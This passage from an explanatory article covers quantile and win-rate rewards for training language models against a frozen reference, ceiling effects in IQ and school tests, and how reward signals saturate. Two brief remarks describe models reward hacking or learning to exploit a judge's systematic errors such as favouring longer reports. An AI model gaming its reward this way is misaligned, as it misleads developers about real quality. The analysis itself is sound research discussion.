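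Matrenok and colleagues compared the methods on two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama and Mistral, and two chat datasets. They trained 225 models with each method. The chat columns below give win rates, corrected for length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a fixed opponent's. The last column gives the average share of tests that the Llama model's programs passed on LeetCode programming problems. All figures are percentages.

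| | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 20.9 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO has the best or equal best result in every column, though its lead is small on Mistral. Without the length correction, DPO beats QRPO on both Mistral data sets, by 49.8 to 46.6 and by 39.0 to 36.7. QRPO and REBEL also favoured long answers much less than DPO and SimPO did. Matrenok and colleagues suspect that turning scores into preferences loses the reward model's built-in correction for length.

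These results are stronger evidence for the method than for the argument about information. REBEL uses the size of the difference between two scores, which quantiles discard, yet it did worse than QRPO in every column. On Magpie-Air, QRPO used a single reference output per prompt, so each training output's estimated quantile was 0 or 1, in effect a loss or a win. More reference outputs helped when the reference model had written the training outputs, but made little difference when a stronger model had written them. The best chat results came with $\beta=0.0003$, and at such small values the probabilities of preferred and rejected outputs both fell, much as they do under DPO.

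Matrenok and colleagues call their rewards absolute because each output gets its own score. The quantile is still norm-referenced, since the same output would have a lower quantile against a stronger reference model. A developer can also reward a function of the quantile and recalculate $Z$. Rewarding $\log u$, for instance, gives exactly the policy of best-of-n sampling with $n=1/\beta+1$, although it did slightly worse than the plain quantile in early tests. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) use the quantile when training for the best of $k$ attempts instead of the average attempt. With ordinary scores, the formula for the best policy depends on that policy's unknown scores, whereas with quantiles they can calculate the policy before training starts.

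### When preferences are the only data

The argument that preferences discard information holds only if the outputs have a meaningful score. For a LeetCode program, that score is the share of tests it passes. For research reports, developers often have only people's choices between pairs, and a reward model estimates scores from those choices. Sriraman and Block doubt that a true numerical reward exists in such cases, beyond a ranking of the outputs.

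If only the order of the scores is meaningful, average scores can mislead. Suppose one policy always writes reports that score 4, and another writes reports that score 0 or 9 equally often. The second has the higher average, 4.5. Replacing every score with its square root keeps all the reports in the same order, but now the first policy averages 2 and the second 1.5. Neither policy's win rate against any opponent changes, which is why Gui and colleagues chose win rate as their objective.

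Zhang and Ranganath require an evaluation to rise with the probability that judges prefer the model's output to an opponent's, and to weight each prompt, output and opponent by how often it occurs. They prove that only one family of measures meets both conditions. Each measure in this family applies an increasing function $h$ to the probability of winning each comparison, then takes the average. Ordinary win rate averages the probabilities themselves. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and there is no KL penalty, every choice of $h$ and of opponent leads to the same best policy. In their experiments, how well the optimization succeeded predicted performance better than the choice of objective did.

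Their theorem covers only evaluations based on preferences, so it gives no reason to ignore a program's test results. It also doesn't settle whether the reward should have a maximum, because $h$ can be either the probability or the log-odds, which has no upper limit. Raising the chance of winning every comparison from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 0.009 to the win rate and 2.3 to the average log-odds. The developer has to decide which number better reflects the value of the improvement, because this can't be determined from preference data.

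## Ceiling effects in tests

A test has a ceiling effect when people of different ability all score near the top of its scale, as the 5-point and 8-point reports did under the quantile reward. Testers have several remedies, and the right one depends on the cause.

### Two sources of a ceiling

The test may lack hard questions. If 30,000 of the million pupils who sit a national examination answer everything correctly, the examiners have plenty of high scorers to compare but no question that distinguishes between them. Or the questions may be hard enough, but the norm group may contain too few high scorers to show how rare a very high score is.

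The Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC-V) had too few high scorers, though it had enough questions. In its Block Design subtest, children copy patterns with coloured blocks and can earn up to 58 points. The examiner converts the points to a scaled score by comparing the child with others of the same age. Scaled scores have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and the maximum was originally 19. In the tables of *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019), a child who has just turned six needs only 39 points to reach 19. Two children of that age with 39 and 58 points therefore used to get the same scaled score.

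The norm group had 2,200 children aged 6 to 16, about 200 for each year of age. If scores follow a normal distribution, about one child in 740 reaches a scaled score of 19, so a group of 200 usually contains nobody at that level. The subtest also has too few hard patterns for eleven-year-olds, who need 52 points for a 19, only six below the maximum.

The quantile reward's ceiling resembles the six-year-olds', because the conversion to a quantile discards a difference that was present in the reward model's scores.

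### Item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that relate a person's chance of answering a question correctly to their ability. Hambleton and Jones, in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, trace it to the work of the American psychometrician Frederic Lord in the early 1950s. Lord pointed out that a person's expected mark is lower on a hard test than on an easy one, even though their ability is the same.

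The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model, named after Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It gives each person an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$, and places both on one scale. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of an opponent. The unit of the scale is the logit.

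The model also gives the amount that one answer reveals about ability, called the item information. If ability rises slightly, the chance of success rises $p(1-p)$ times as much, which is the slope of the curve. The answer is also partly a matter of luck, and its variance is $p(1-p)$. Information is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

$$I=\frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)}=p(1-p).$$

Information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. This gives the number of questions needed for a given precision.

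| Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Chance of success | Information per question | Questions that equal one at a gap of 0 | Questions for a standard error of 0.5 logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 2.4 | 38 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 14 | 226 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 101 | 1,622 |

When the gap between ability and difficulty is large, each additional logit multiplies the number of questions needed by about 2.7. Questions that are much too hard are as uninformative as questions that are much too easy, because $p(1-p)$ is the same whether the chance of success is 2 or 98 per cent.

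Short tests do even worse than the table suggests. Someone whose ability is four logits above the difficulty of every question on a 16-question test has about a 75 per cent chance of getting them all right. The ability that best fits a perfect score is infinite, just as the Bradley–Terry model assigns an infinite lead to an output that always wins.

The same arithmetic applies to a judge's comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a report with a 99 per cent chance of beating the frozen copy's report is about 4.6 logits better. Comparing them gives about one twenty-fifth as much information as comparing two equally good reports.

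These figures depend on the model's assumptions. Hambleton and Jones call item response models "strong" because the common ones assume that a single ability underlies all the answers. The Rasch model also assumes that the chance of a correct answer rises equally steeply with ability for every question. More complex models let the steepness vary and allow for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

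### Teachers whose pupils are near the top

A test's ceiling can also affect judgements about teachers. A value-added score estimates a teacher's effect as the average difference between pupils' results and the results predicted from their earlier scores.

Suppose a test has 40 questions, all of difficulty 0. A pupil whose ability rises from 0 to 1 logit can expect to go from 20 marks to 29, but a pupil who rises from 4 to 5 logits can expect to go only from 39.3 to 39.7. Even if the predicted scores allow for the small gains that high scorers usually make, a teacher who raises such pupils' ability by a whole logit ends up less than half a mark ahead of one who doesn't raise it at all.

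Koedel and Betts (2010), in *Value Added to What?*, simulated test ceilings of different severity and re-estimated teachers' value-added scores under each. The estimates hardly changed over a wide range of severity, and changed substantially only when the ceiling approached that of a minimum-competency test, which checks basic skills that most pupils already have.

One likely reason is that most classes include pupils well below the ceiling. A good teacher raises their scores too, so the results still distinguish between teachers. A policy that beats its reference on some prompts and loses on others resembles such a mixed class, whereas one that wins almost everywhere is more like a class taking a minimum-competency test, where most pupils score near the ceiling.

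### A college entrance test for twelve-year-olds

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, dealt with the ceiling on school achievement tests by letting pupils aged 12 or 13 take the SAT, a college entrance test for students four or five years older. Pupils qualified by scoring in the top 3 per cent on their school's ordinary achievement test (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006, *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*). Few had studied algebra formally.

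These pupils had all scored near the top of the ordinary test, but their SAT scores spread out so widely that the distribution was indistinguishable from that of high-school students. Duke TIP's *Above-Level Testing is an Important Tool for Assessing the Educational Needs* (2018), a leaflet from a university talent search, compares grade-level testing to measuring every child with a four-foot stick.

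A wider spread is useful only if it reflects real differences, and the study followed its participants for decades to find out. One analysis divided pupils in the top 1 per cent by SAT mathematics score and compared the top quarter, who averaged 620, with the bottom quarter, who averaged 455. More than twenty years later, the top quarter had earned more doctorates and patents, and more of them had high incomes or tenured posts at leading universities. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, report a similar pattern among more than 2,300 participants grouped by their combined mathematics and verbal scores. Across the study, about 30 per cent of those who had scored at least 500 on either section earned doctorates, as did 50 per cent of those who had scored at least 700, compared with about 1 per cent of the general population.

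Better teaching may explain part of the gap. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) notes that talent searches invite pupils who reach the average for college-bound seniors to summer courses, where they typically complete a full high-school course in three weeks. High scorers were therefore more likely to get this help. Still, the results are hard to explain if the differences hidden by the school test were just noise.

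A ceiling can also hide what a person is best at, because a pupil who gets the maximum score in every subject looks equally good at all of them. The researchers also gave one group of 563 participants tests of spatial ability, again meant for high-school seniors. Among the 160 who had published certain kinds of work or obtained a patent by age 48, mathematics and verbal scores accounted for 10.5 per cent of the variation in the field of their achievement, and spatial scores accounted for another 7.5 per cent. If the group had taken the same tests at 17 or 18, nearly all of them would have scored at the top.

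The SAT was above these pupils' level only for a time. By high school, both the top and bottom quarters were scoring near its ceiling, so it no longer readily distinguished them. A few of the most able pupils had reached the ceiling before they were 13.

### Scores beyond the norm group

The WISC-V's publisher instead extended the scale without adding questions. The new norms raise the maximum scaled score from 19 to 28, and the maximum for composite scores, such as the full-scale IQ, to 210. The six-year-old with 39 points on Block Design still gets 19, but the one with 58 now gets 28.

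Raiford and colleagues checked the extended norms on 108 highly gifted children. Full-scale IQ rose for about 43 per cent of them, so the extended norms separated some children who had the same score under the old norms. The group's average rose only from 134.9 to 136.3, and its highest full-scale IQ from 156 to 162. The highest composite score of any kind was 180.

The top of the new scale therefore lies far beyond anyone in either group. Only 16 of the 2,200 children in the norm group had any composite of 150 or more. To assign scores above that level, the publisher has to assume that scores still follow the normal curve. On that curve, about one person in nine trillion reaches 210, and nine trillion is many times the number of people who have ever lived.

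Very high IQ scores may be more common than the normal curve predicts. The Gifted Development Center in Denver, where two of the extended norms' five authors worked, calculated that Colorado's 575,000 schoolchildren should include fewer than six with an IQ above 168. It reported finding more than 115 in ten years. But other explanations are possible. The children it saw over ten years came from a larger population than one year's schoolchildren, and some families may have travelled from other states. The centre also used an old form of the Stanford–Binet test, whose outdated norms may have inflated the scores.

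Despite this doubt, extended scores can rank children. A child with 58 points on Block Design did better than a child with 39, whatever the shape of the curve. But estimates of how rare the better performance is, and how many scaled points it deserves, depend on the extrapolation.

### Signs of a ceiling

The clearest sign of a ceiling effect is that a large share of people get full or nearly full marks. The distribution also becomes skewed, with a long tail of low scores and a steep edge at the top. If people retake the test as they improve, the average rises towards the maximum and the variance shrinks.

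If the raw marks bunch together, the test probably has too few hard questions. If the raw marks are well spread but the converted scores bunch together, as they did for six-year-olds on Block Design, the problem is in the norms.

Near the top of a test, measurement error grows on the ability scale but shrinks in marks. If someone of ability 0 could sit the same 40-question test repeatedly without learning anything, their marks would have a standard deviation of about 3.2. For someone of ability 4, the standard deviation would be only 0.8, so that person's result looks more dependable. Yet the standard error of estimated ability is about 0.3 logits for the first person and 1.2 for the second. Marks are stable for people whose ability is far above the difficulty of the questions, but they reveal little about differences in ability because nearly all of these people get nearly the same mark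 every time.

High, closely bunched scores can also mean that everyone has learned the material, as Glaser found with programmed instruction. A harder test can distinguish this from a ceiling effect. If its scores spread out and the differences persist on another occasion, the first test was too easy to reveal them.

Results from other years can also help show whether an extreme score is informative. In *How Do Test Scores at the Floor and Ceiling Affect Value-Added Estimates?*, Resch and Isenberg (2014) looked at pupils in a large urban district who got the lowest possible score in one year. On average, these pupils also scored at or near the bottom in other years, so the lowest score was informative about them.

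### Which remedy fits which source

If the test lacks hard questions, the tester has to add some, because new norms can't separate two people who both answered everything correctly. The new questions should be close in difficulty to the ability level of the people the tester wants to tell apart, since easy questions add little information about them (see the table of item information). Comparing results on the old and new versions also requires linking, which places both versions on one scale using questions or test-takers they have in common.

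In an adaptive test, the computer updates its estimate of a person's ability after each answer and picks the next question to provide the most information. Under the Rasch model, that is the question whose difficulty is closest to the estimate. A strong candidate can therefore skip dozens of easy questions, but only if the question bank contains hard ones. If the hardest question has a difficulty of 3 logits, every question will be at least 4 logits too easy for a person with an ability of 7 logits.

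If the questions are hard enough but the norm group has too few high scorers, the tester can recruit more of them or extend the norms by extrapolation. If the tester only needs to rank the test-takers, the raw marks are enough. Above-level testing addresses both easy questions and a shortage of high scorers, because a test designed for an older group has harder questions and a norm group with more people at the required level.

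Statistical models for censored scores are useful when nobody can repeat the test. They treat full marks as a lower bound on a pupil's underlying score and estimate the missing part of the distribution. Suppose the median mark is 30 out of 40 and 16 per cent of pupils get full marks. If the underlying scores follow a normal curve, 40 is one standard deviation above the mean, so the standard deviation is 10, and the pupils at the ceiling would have averaged about 45 on a longer scale. That estimate may be enough to correct a school's average, but it can't rank these pupils because it doesn't show which of them would have scored 41 and which 60.

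For a model trained against a frozen copy, the remedy depends on what the judge records. If the judge scores each report and can still tell good reports from better ones, the developer can use the scores or margins instead of quantiles, much as a tester can return to the raw marks. If the judge records only wins and losses, the copy's reports serve as both the norm group and the test questions. Rescaling the results can't distinguish between two reports that both won, so the developer needs stronger opponents or a judge who records more than the winner.

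## What happens to the reward once the model passes the reference

A company that trains its model against a frozen copy for long enough will see nearly every new report win. A pessimist could argue from this that a relative reward can't take a model far beyond its reference:

1. A relative reward has a maximum.
2. A policy well above its reference scores close to that maximum on almost every output.
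3. Outputs with equal rewards teach the policy nothing.
4. A relative reward therefore can't supervise a policy that is well above its reference.

The argument applies only to policies well above the reference. A policy that wins 60 per cent of the time has already passed the reference, but its comparisons are almost as informative as at the start of training (the item information is 0.24 instead of 0.25). A policy that wins 99 per cent of the time is a harder case, and in that case each premise holds only for some rewards or under some conditions.

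### Rewards without a maximum

Win rates and quantiles can't exceed 1, but score margins and log-odds can keep growing as long as the underlying scores do. A developer could therefore remove the ceiling in principle by switching to log-odds, but these are hard to estimate when one side nearly always wins.

Suppose a report has a 99 per cent chance of beating a random report by the frozen copy, so its log-odds of winning are 4.6. The developer estimates them by having a judge compare the report with 100 of the copy's reports. The report has a 37 per cent chance of winning all 100, which makes the estimate infinite. One loss gives an estimate of 4.6 and two losses give 3.9. The second loss lowers the reward by as much as a drop in the chance of winning from 67 to 50 per cent would.

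Statisticians often deal with this by adding half a win and half a loss to the count. The estimate is then always finite, but it has a maximum again. A report can score at most 5.3 after 100 comparisons and at most 3.7 after 20.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a reward model's scores stay finite because the model underfits one-sided preferences. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on when the developer stops training the reward model. In the simplest case, where training adjusts only this gap, training for ten times as many steps adds about 2.3 points to it. A large margin over the frozen copy may therefore reflect the length of the reward model's training as well as the quality of the report.

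An unbounded reward can also make the KL penalty ineffective. If the reward is the log-odds of winning, the best policy never writes an output that always loses, however large $\beta$ is. The penalty stays effective if the reward is bounded. Suppose the reference model writes two reports on a question equally often, and judges always prefer the first. If the reward is the chance of beating a random reference report, counting a tie as half a win, the first report gets 0.75 and the second 0.25. The best policy then writes the first report 148 times as often as the second when $\beta=0.1$, but only 1.6 times as often when $\beta=1$.

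A finer scale is useful only if the judge's numbers follow quality. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model with a judge model that compared each answer with a fixed anchor answer. The developers tried rewards based on the judge's preference logits, the raw numbers behind its probability of choosing one answer over the other, but answers that were barely better than the anchor, or no better at all, got nearly the maximum reward. Scoring each answer separately squeezed the rewards in each group into about a quarter of the available range. The developers also tried five verdicts, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, which they converted to a scale from 0 to 1. This reward worked better than the alternatives, even though it was coarse and had a maximum.

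### The top of the quantile scale

Unlike a record of wins and losses, an exact quantile always gives different scores to two reports of different quality, however far both are above the reference. But near the top of the scale, the same difference in quality produces a smaller difference in score.

The table shows how quickly this happens if the reference model's scores follow a normal distribution. The last column gives the chance that a report equals or beats all 20 reference reports in a sample, and so gets a full score of 1.

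| Standard deviations above the reference mean | Exact quantile | Reference reports needed to expect one as good | Chance of a full score with 20 reference reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 6 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.977 | 44 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.99865 | 740 | 97% |
| 4 | 0.99997 | 32,000 | 99.9% |

With 20 reference reports, even a report at the reference model's 99th percentile gets a full score 82 per cent of the time. Reports at 3 and 4 standard deviations above the reference model's mean get different scores only if at least one reference report falls between them. With 20 reference reports, the chance of that is under 3 per cent. The developer would need about 530 reference reports per prompt for a 50 per cent chance and about 2,300 for a 95 per cent chance.

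A policy that wins 99 per cent of the time scores, on average, about 3.3 standard deviations above the reference, if both have the same spread of scores. With 20 reference reports per prompt, about 90 per cent of the policy's reports get a full score, and in about half of the groups of eight, all eight do. Comparing each report with a single opponent is worse, because all eight reports win in about 92 per cent of groups.

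The remaining differences are mostly between the policy's weak reports and the rest. Raising a report from two standard deviations below the policy's average to one below adds about 0.09 to its exact quantile. Raising it from one below to the average adds 0.01, and from the average to one above adds 0.0005. A quantile reward can therefore keep training the policy to avoid its worst reports long after it has almost stopped rewarding improvements to the best ones.

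Because exact quantiles keep the order, a developer could also spread out the values near the top of the scale. Matrenok and colleagues describe a transformation that converts each quantile back into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.99865 becomes 3 and 0.99997 becomes 4. With exact quantiles, this would restore the lost differences. But a report that beats all 20 reference reports has an estimated quantile of 1, which the transformation turns into infinity, as log-odds would.

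### Examples from a stronger model

Matrenok and colleagues use this loss of resolution to explain why extra reference outputs barely helped on Magpie-Air, a data set whose answers came from a stronger model than the ones they were training. These answers lie in the sparse right tail of the reference scores, where extra samples rarely land. Extra samples do help to place the reference model's own answers more precisely, because those answers lie where reference scores are dense.

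Training on the stronger model's answers nevertheless worked very well, even with a single reference output per prompt. Much of the improvement may have come from the quality of those answers. Each one gives the policy an example of good work, and the reward only has to be high enough for training to make that answer more probable.

Imitation alone achieved much less. When Matrenok and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model only on the preferred answers in Magpie-Air, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.1 to 23.0 per cent, compared with 50.6 with quantile rewards. The same fine-tuning lowered the Mistral model's win rate from 27.6 to 25.3. Imitation doesn't use the poor answers. In a preference data set for which they report quantiles, the preferred answers averaged about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. Over thousands of prompts, that difference is clear even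 if each reward records only a win or a loss against a single reference output. The most likely explanation is that the policy learned from good examples and a rough separation of good from poor, and didn't need fine distinctions among the best.

The results also depended on the KL penalty. With $\beta=0.003$, the stronger model's answers gave the best results, but with $\beta=0.1$ the reference model's own outputs did better. At $\beta=0.0003$, which gave the best chat scores, only answers above about the 0.998 quantile should gain probability, so training relies on the network to move probability from the other answers to better ones. Matrenok and colleagues saw models improve rapidly in this regime and later deteriorate sharply.

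This is weak evidence about a policy that has surpassed its reference without help from a stronger model, because such a policy learns only from its own reports. An average quantile of 0.91 is also well below a 99 per cent win rate.

### Learning from nearly equal rewards

Exactly equal rewards contribute nothing to an update, but exact quantiles are only nearly equal, so learning should slow down rather than stop. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a limit on how fast it can go. Let $V$ be the variance of the rewards that the starting policy's outputs earn on the same prompt, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is then at least

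$$t \;\geq\; c\,V^{-1/3},$$

where $c$ depends on the size of the improvement, the weight of the KL penalty, the maximum length of an output and how sensitive the network is to its parameters. The limit applies both to the reward used in training and to the true quality that it is meant to measure.

The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, shrinks as the variance of the rewards shrinks. That result alone would allow a slow start followed by rapid progress. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient can't suddenly become large.

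Exact quantiles have a standard deviation of 0.29 for a policy identical to its reference and about 0.035 for the policy that wins 99 per cent of the time, so the variance is about 70 times smaller for the second policy. If training restarted from that policy, the minimum time would be about four times as long. The actual slowdown could be greater, because the theorem gives only a lower limit on training time.

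An accurate ranking doesn't prevent the slowdown. A reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still give almost the same score to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce, as an exact quantile does when those outputs are far above the reference. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can improve true quality arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. They also prove that the best reward model for one starting policy can be a poor choice for another. By the same reasoning, comparison with a frozen copy can work well early in a policy's training and poorly later.

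These proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, while real training estimates the gradient from a sample of outputs. The two results comparing reward models also assume that every possible output has its own adjustable parameter, but changing a real network's response to one prompt affects its responses to many others.

Razin and colleagues therefore tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true quality and trained five new reward models to imitate its preferences. These models ranked pairs of the Pythia model's outputs correctly only 59 to 66 per cent of the time, but their scores were well separated, with variances between 0.31 and 0.63. A sixth reward kept ArmoRM's ranking exactly but compressed the scores to a variance of 0.11. All the rewards were on the same overall scale.

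The perfectly accurate reward improved true quality significantly more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the imitations did better than ArmoRM itself, whose variance was 0.26. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of a reward and −0.28 with its accuracy on the model's own outputs. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, where true quality levelled off sooner with the imitations and sometimes fell because of reward hacking.

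### Groups in which every output succeeds

Even when all the rewards are equal, the KL penalty may still change the policy. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, measured this in models that act over several turns, for example to solve a puzzle or navigate a website. They sorted prompts into six equal groups by the variance of the rewards. The part of the gradient from the reward grew with the variance, while the part from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied outputs was about the same in every group. On prompts where the policy always wins, the KL penalty can therefore dominate and pull the policy back towards the reference.

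Wang and colleagues link this imbalance to a failure they call template collapse, in which a model's reasoning still looks varied but no longer depends on the particular problem. Updating only on the prompts with the highest reward variance improved the reasoning and the results.

Developers can also create differences in reward within a group of solutions that would otherwise all score the same. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained two Qwen3 models only on mathematics problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. In one version, they replaced two of the eight solutions with wrong ones that the model had been told to write. In another, they left the solutions unchanged and added three zeros to the list of rewards before calculating the advantages, so that every correct solution counted as above average. The table gives average scores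 on eight benchmarks.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| GRPO with zeros added to the rewards | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| GRPO with a reward model's score added | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| GRPO with two wrong solutions | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Ordinary GRPO may have helped because a model can solve a problem eight times out of eight and still fail it later. A model with a 95 per cent success rate gets all eight right about two times in three. The added zeros helped the smaller model but hurt the larger one, so non-zero advantages alone aren't enough to ensure improvement. The wrong solutions were more useful, presumably because they gave the models specific mistakes to avoid.

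For research reports, a developer could similarly add deliberately poor reports to each group. This might keep the policy from getting worse, but it wouldn't show which of two excellent reports is better. Adding a reward model's score comes closer to solving that problem, because the score can differ between two correct solutions.

### Enlarging small differences

If the rewards differ only slightly, the training program can multiply the differences. GRPO does this automatically when it divides by the group's standard deviation. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two outputs, only the sign of the difference affects the result. Rewards of 0.99865 and 0.99997 then give advantages of −1 and +1, as rewards of 0.2 and 0.9 would.

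Larger groups behave similarly. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, shows that the squares of a group's advantages add up to the same total unless all the rewards are equal. If seven outputs tie and an eighth scores higher, the eighth gets an advantage of about 2.5 and each of the others gets about −0.35, whether the difference is a hundredth of a point or a whole point.

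This would largely solve the problem of small differences if the judge were perfect, but it also enlarges a real judge's errors. If the judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 on the quantile scale, real differences account for 97 per cent of the variation in rewards while the policy is still identical to its reference. Once the policy wins 99 per cent of comparisons, they account for only about 32 per cent, and the rest is noise, even though the advantages are just as large as before. These percentages come from the testers' reliability formula, applied to a group of reports instead of a class of pupils.

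An experiment in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) suggests that this matters in practice. It compared 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained on a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores with and without the division. Removing the division raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent and the score on a creative-writing benchmark from 61.1 to 68.1. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with a definite right answer, where the reward contained no noise.

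Dividing by the standard deviation does less harm when the rewards are wins and losses. A group of eight with at least one of each can't have a very small standard deviation, and *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* calculates that the division scales up rewards in the most lopsided group only about 1.5 times as much as in an evenly split one. The greater danger is that a rare loss may be the judge's mistake. Suppose two reports, 3 and 4 standard deviations above the reference mean, each face a separate random opponent, and only one wins. The winner is the better report 98 per cent of the time if the judge never errs, but only 53 per cent of the time if the judge picks the wrong winner in 1 comparison out of 100. Even then, GRPO would give a single loser in a group of eight an advantage of about −2.5.

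Errors that affect every output in a group equally are harmless, because subtracting the group's average removes them. Judge models often favour the answer that comes first, so Beam's developers kept the order of policy and anchor the same for all the answers to a prompt, and the bias cancelled out.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards stretches the top of the win-rate scale but doesn't remove the ceiling. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites the result that, for large groups, this division amounts to maximizing $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$, here the win rate. At a 99 per cent win rate, a policy has 1 per cent of the original scale left to gain, but about 6 per cent of the stretched scale.

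### Two rewards that failed in QUEST

Xie and colleagues found that scores crowded at both ends of the scale while they were developing the reward for QUEST's research reports. At first, a judge model graded each report by itself, marking every criterion as not satisfied, partially satisfied or satisfied. About half the reports scored close to 1, which made it extremely hard to tell good reports from poor ones. Xie and colleagues suspect that the judge was too generous because it had nothing to compare the reports with. This method used no reference model, so the crowding near 1 came from the criteria or the judge, not from a reference ceiling.

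A teacher model then wrote a report on each question, and the policy's report scored 1 for beating the teacher's, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The policy was still much weaker than the teacher and lost nearly every time, so the rewards fell towards zero and were useless both for choosing examples to imitate and for reinforcement learning. The rewards are just as uninformative when the policy always beats the reference.

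In the final version, the judge scores both reports side by side. The comparison score is the policy's weighted total divided by the sum of the two totals, so equal reports get 0.5. The reward rises in steps from 0 to 1 as this score goes from 0.425 to 0.5, which is when the policy's total is between about 74 and 100 per cent of the reference's. Xie and colleagues therefore made the reward vary only in a narrow range just below the reference. Their model improved substantially on open-ended tasks during reinforcement learning.

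This design deliberately has a reference ceiling. Once a report matches the reference, only its citations can raise the reward, from 0.75 when the cited pages support none of its claims to 1 when they support all of them. If the policy began to beat the reference regularly, the developers could move the steps above 0.5, but only slightly, because even a perfect report gets only 0.526 against a reference that scores 9 out of 10.

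### The cost of keeping the same reference

A fixed reference becomes a worse guide as the policy improves, but the signal doesn't disappear at any particular win rate. The table shows how much of the signal is lost for groups of eight reports when each report has the same independent chance of beating its opponent. The middle columns are for a perfect judge, and the last column is for a judge that picks the wrong winner in 1 out of 100 comparisons.

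| True win rate | Groups with both wins and losses | Reports written per such group | Recorded losses that are judge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 8 | 1% |
| 90% | 57% | 14 | 8% |
| 99% | 8% | about 100 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | about 1,000 | 91% |

Once the model wins almost every comparison, each tenfold cut in its loss rate makes useful groups about ten times rarer. A developer who can generate and judge reports cheaply might accept that for a while, but judge errors will probably become a problem before the rarity does. When the true loss rate falls below the judge's error rate, most recorded losses are mistakes, and training mainly penalizes reports that deserved to win.

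Repeated judging can postpone this. If the errors are independent, taking the majority of three verdicts cuts an error rate of 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent, but requires three times as many judgements. It does not reduce errors that the judge makes every time, such as always preferring the longer report. These are also the errors that a policy can learn to exploit, and when real improvements add almost nothing to the reward, exploiting the judge's errors may be the easiest way left to increase it.

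## Learning beyond the quality of the examples compared

If two excellent reports always beat those of a frozen copy of the model, comparing them with the copy's reports can't show which of the two is better. But a developer could also pair each of the copy's reports with one from a still weaker model, and train the current model to prefer the better report in each pair. Experiments suggest that comparisons among weaker outputs can often teach a stronger model, which is a separate question from whether a reward can rank outputs that are better than the reference's.

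### Three headings or two

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two paired answers, even when both are too weak to be worth imitating. They call this difference the delta.

In their simplest test, Geng and colleagues measured an answer's quality by its number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model made by Meta, wrote 5.9 headings on average. They trained some copies of the model to imitate answers with a fixed number of headings, and used DPO to train others to prefer one answer in a pair.

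| Training | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

The model wrote fewer headings after imitating answers with three headings, but far more after learning to prefer those answers to ones with two. The last two rows are controls in which the pairs were reversed or equal. If preference training simply encouraged headings, the number would have risen in those rows too.

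### Answers from weaker models

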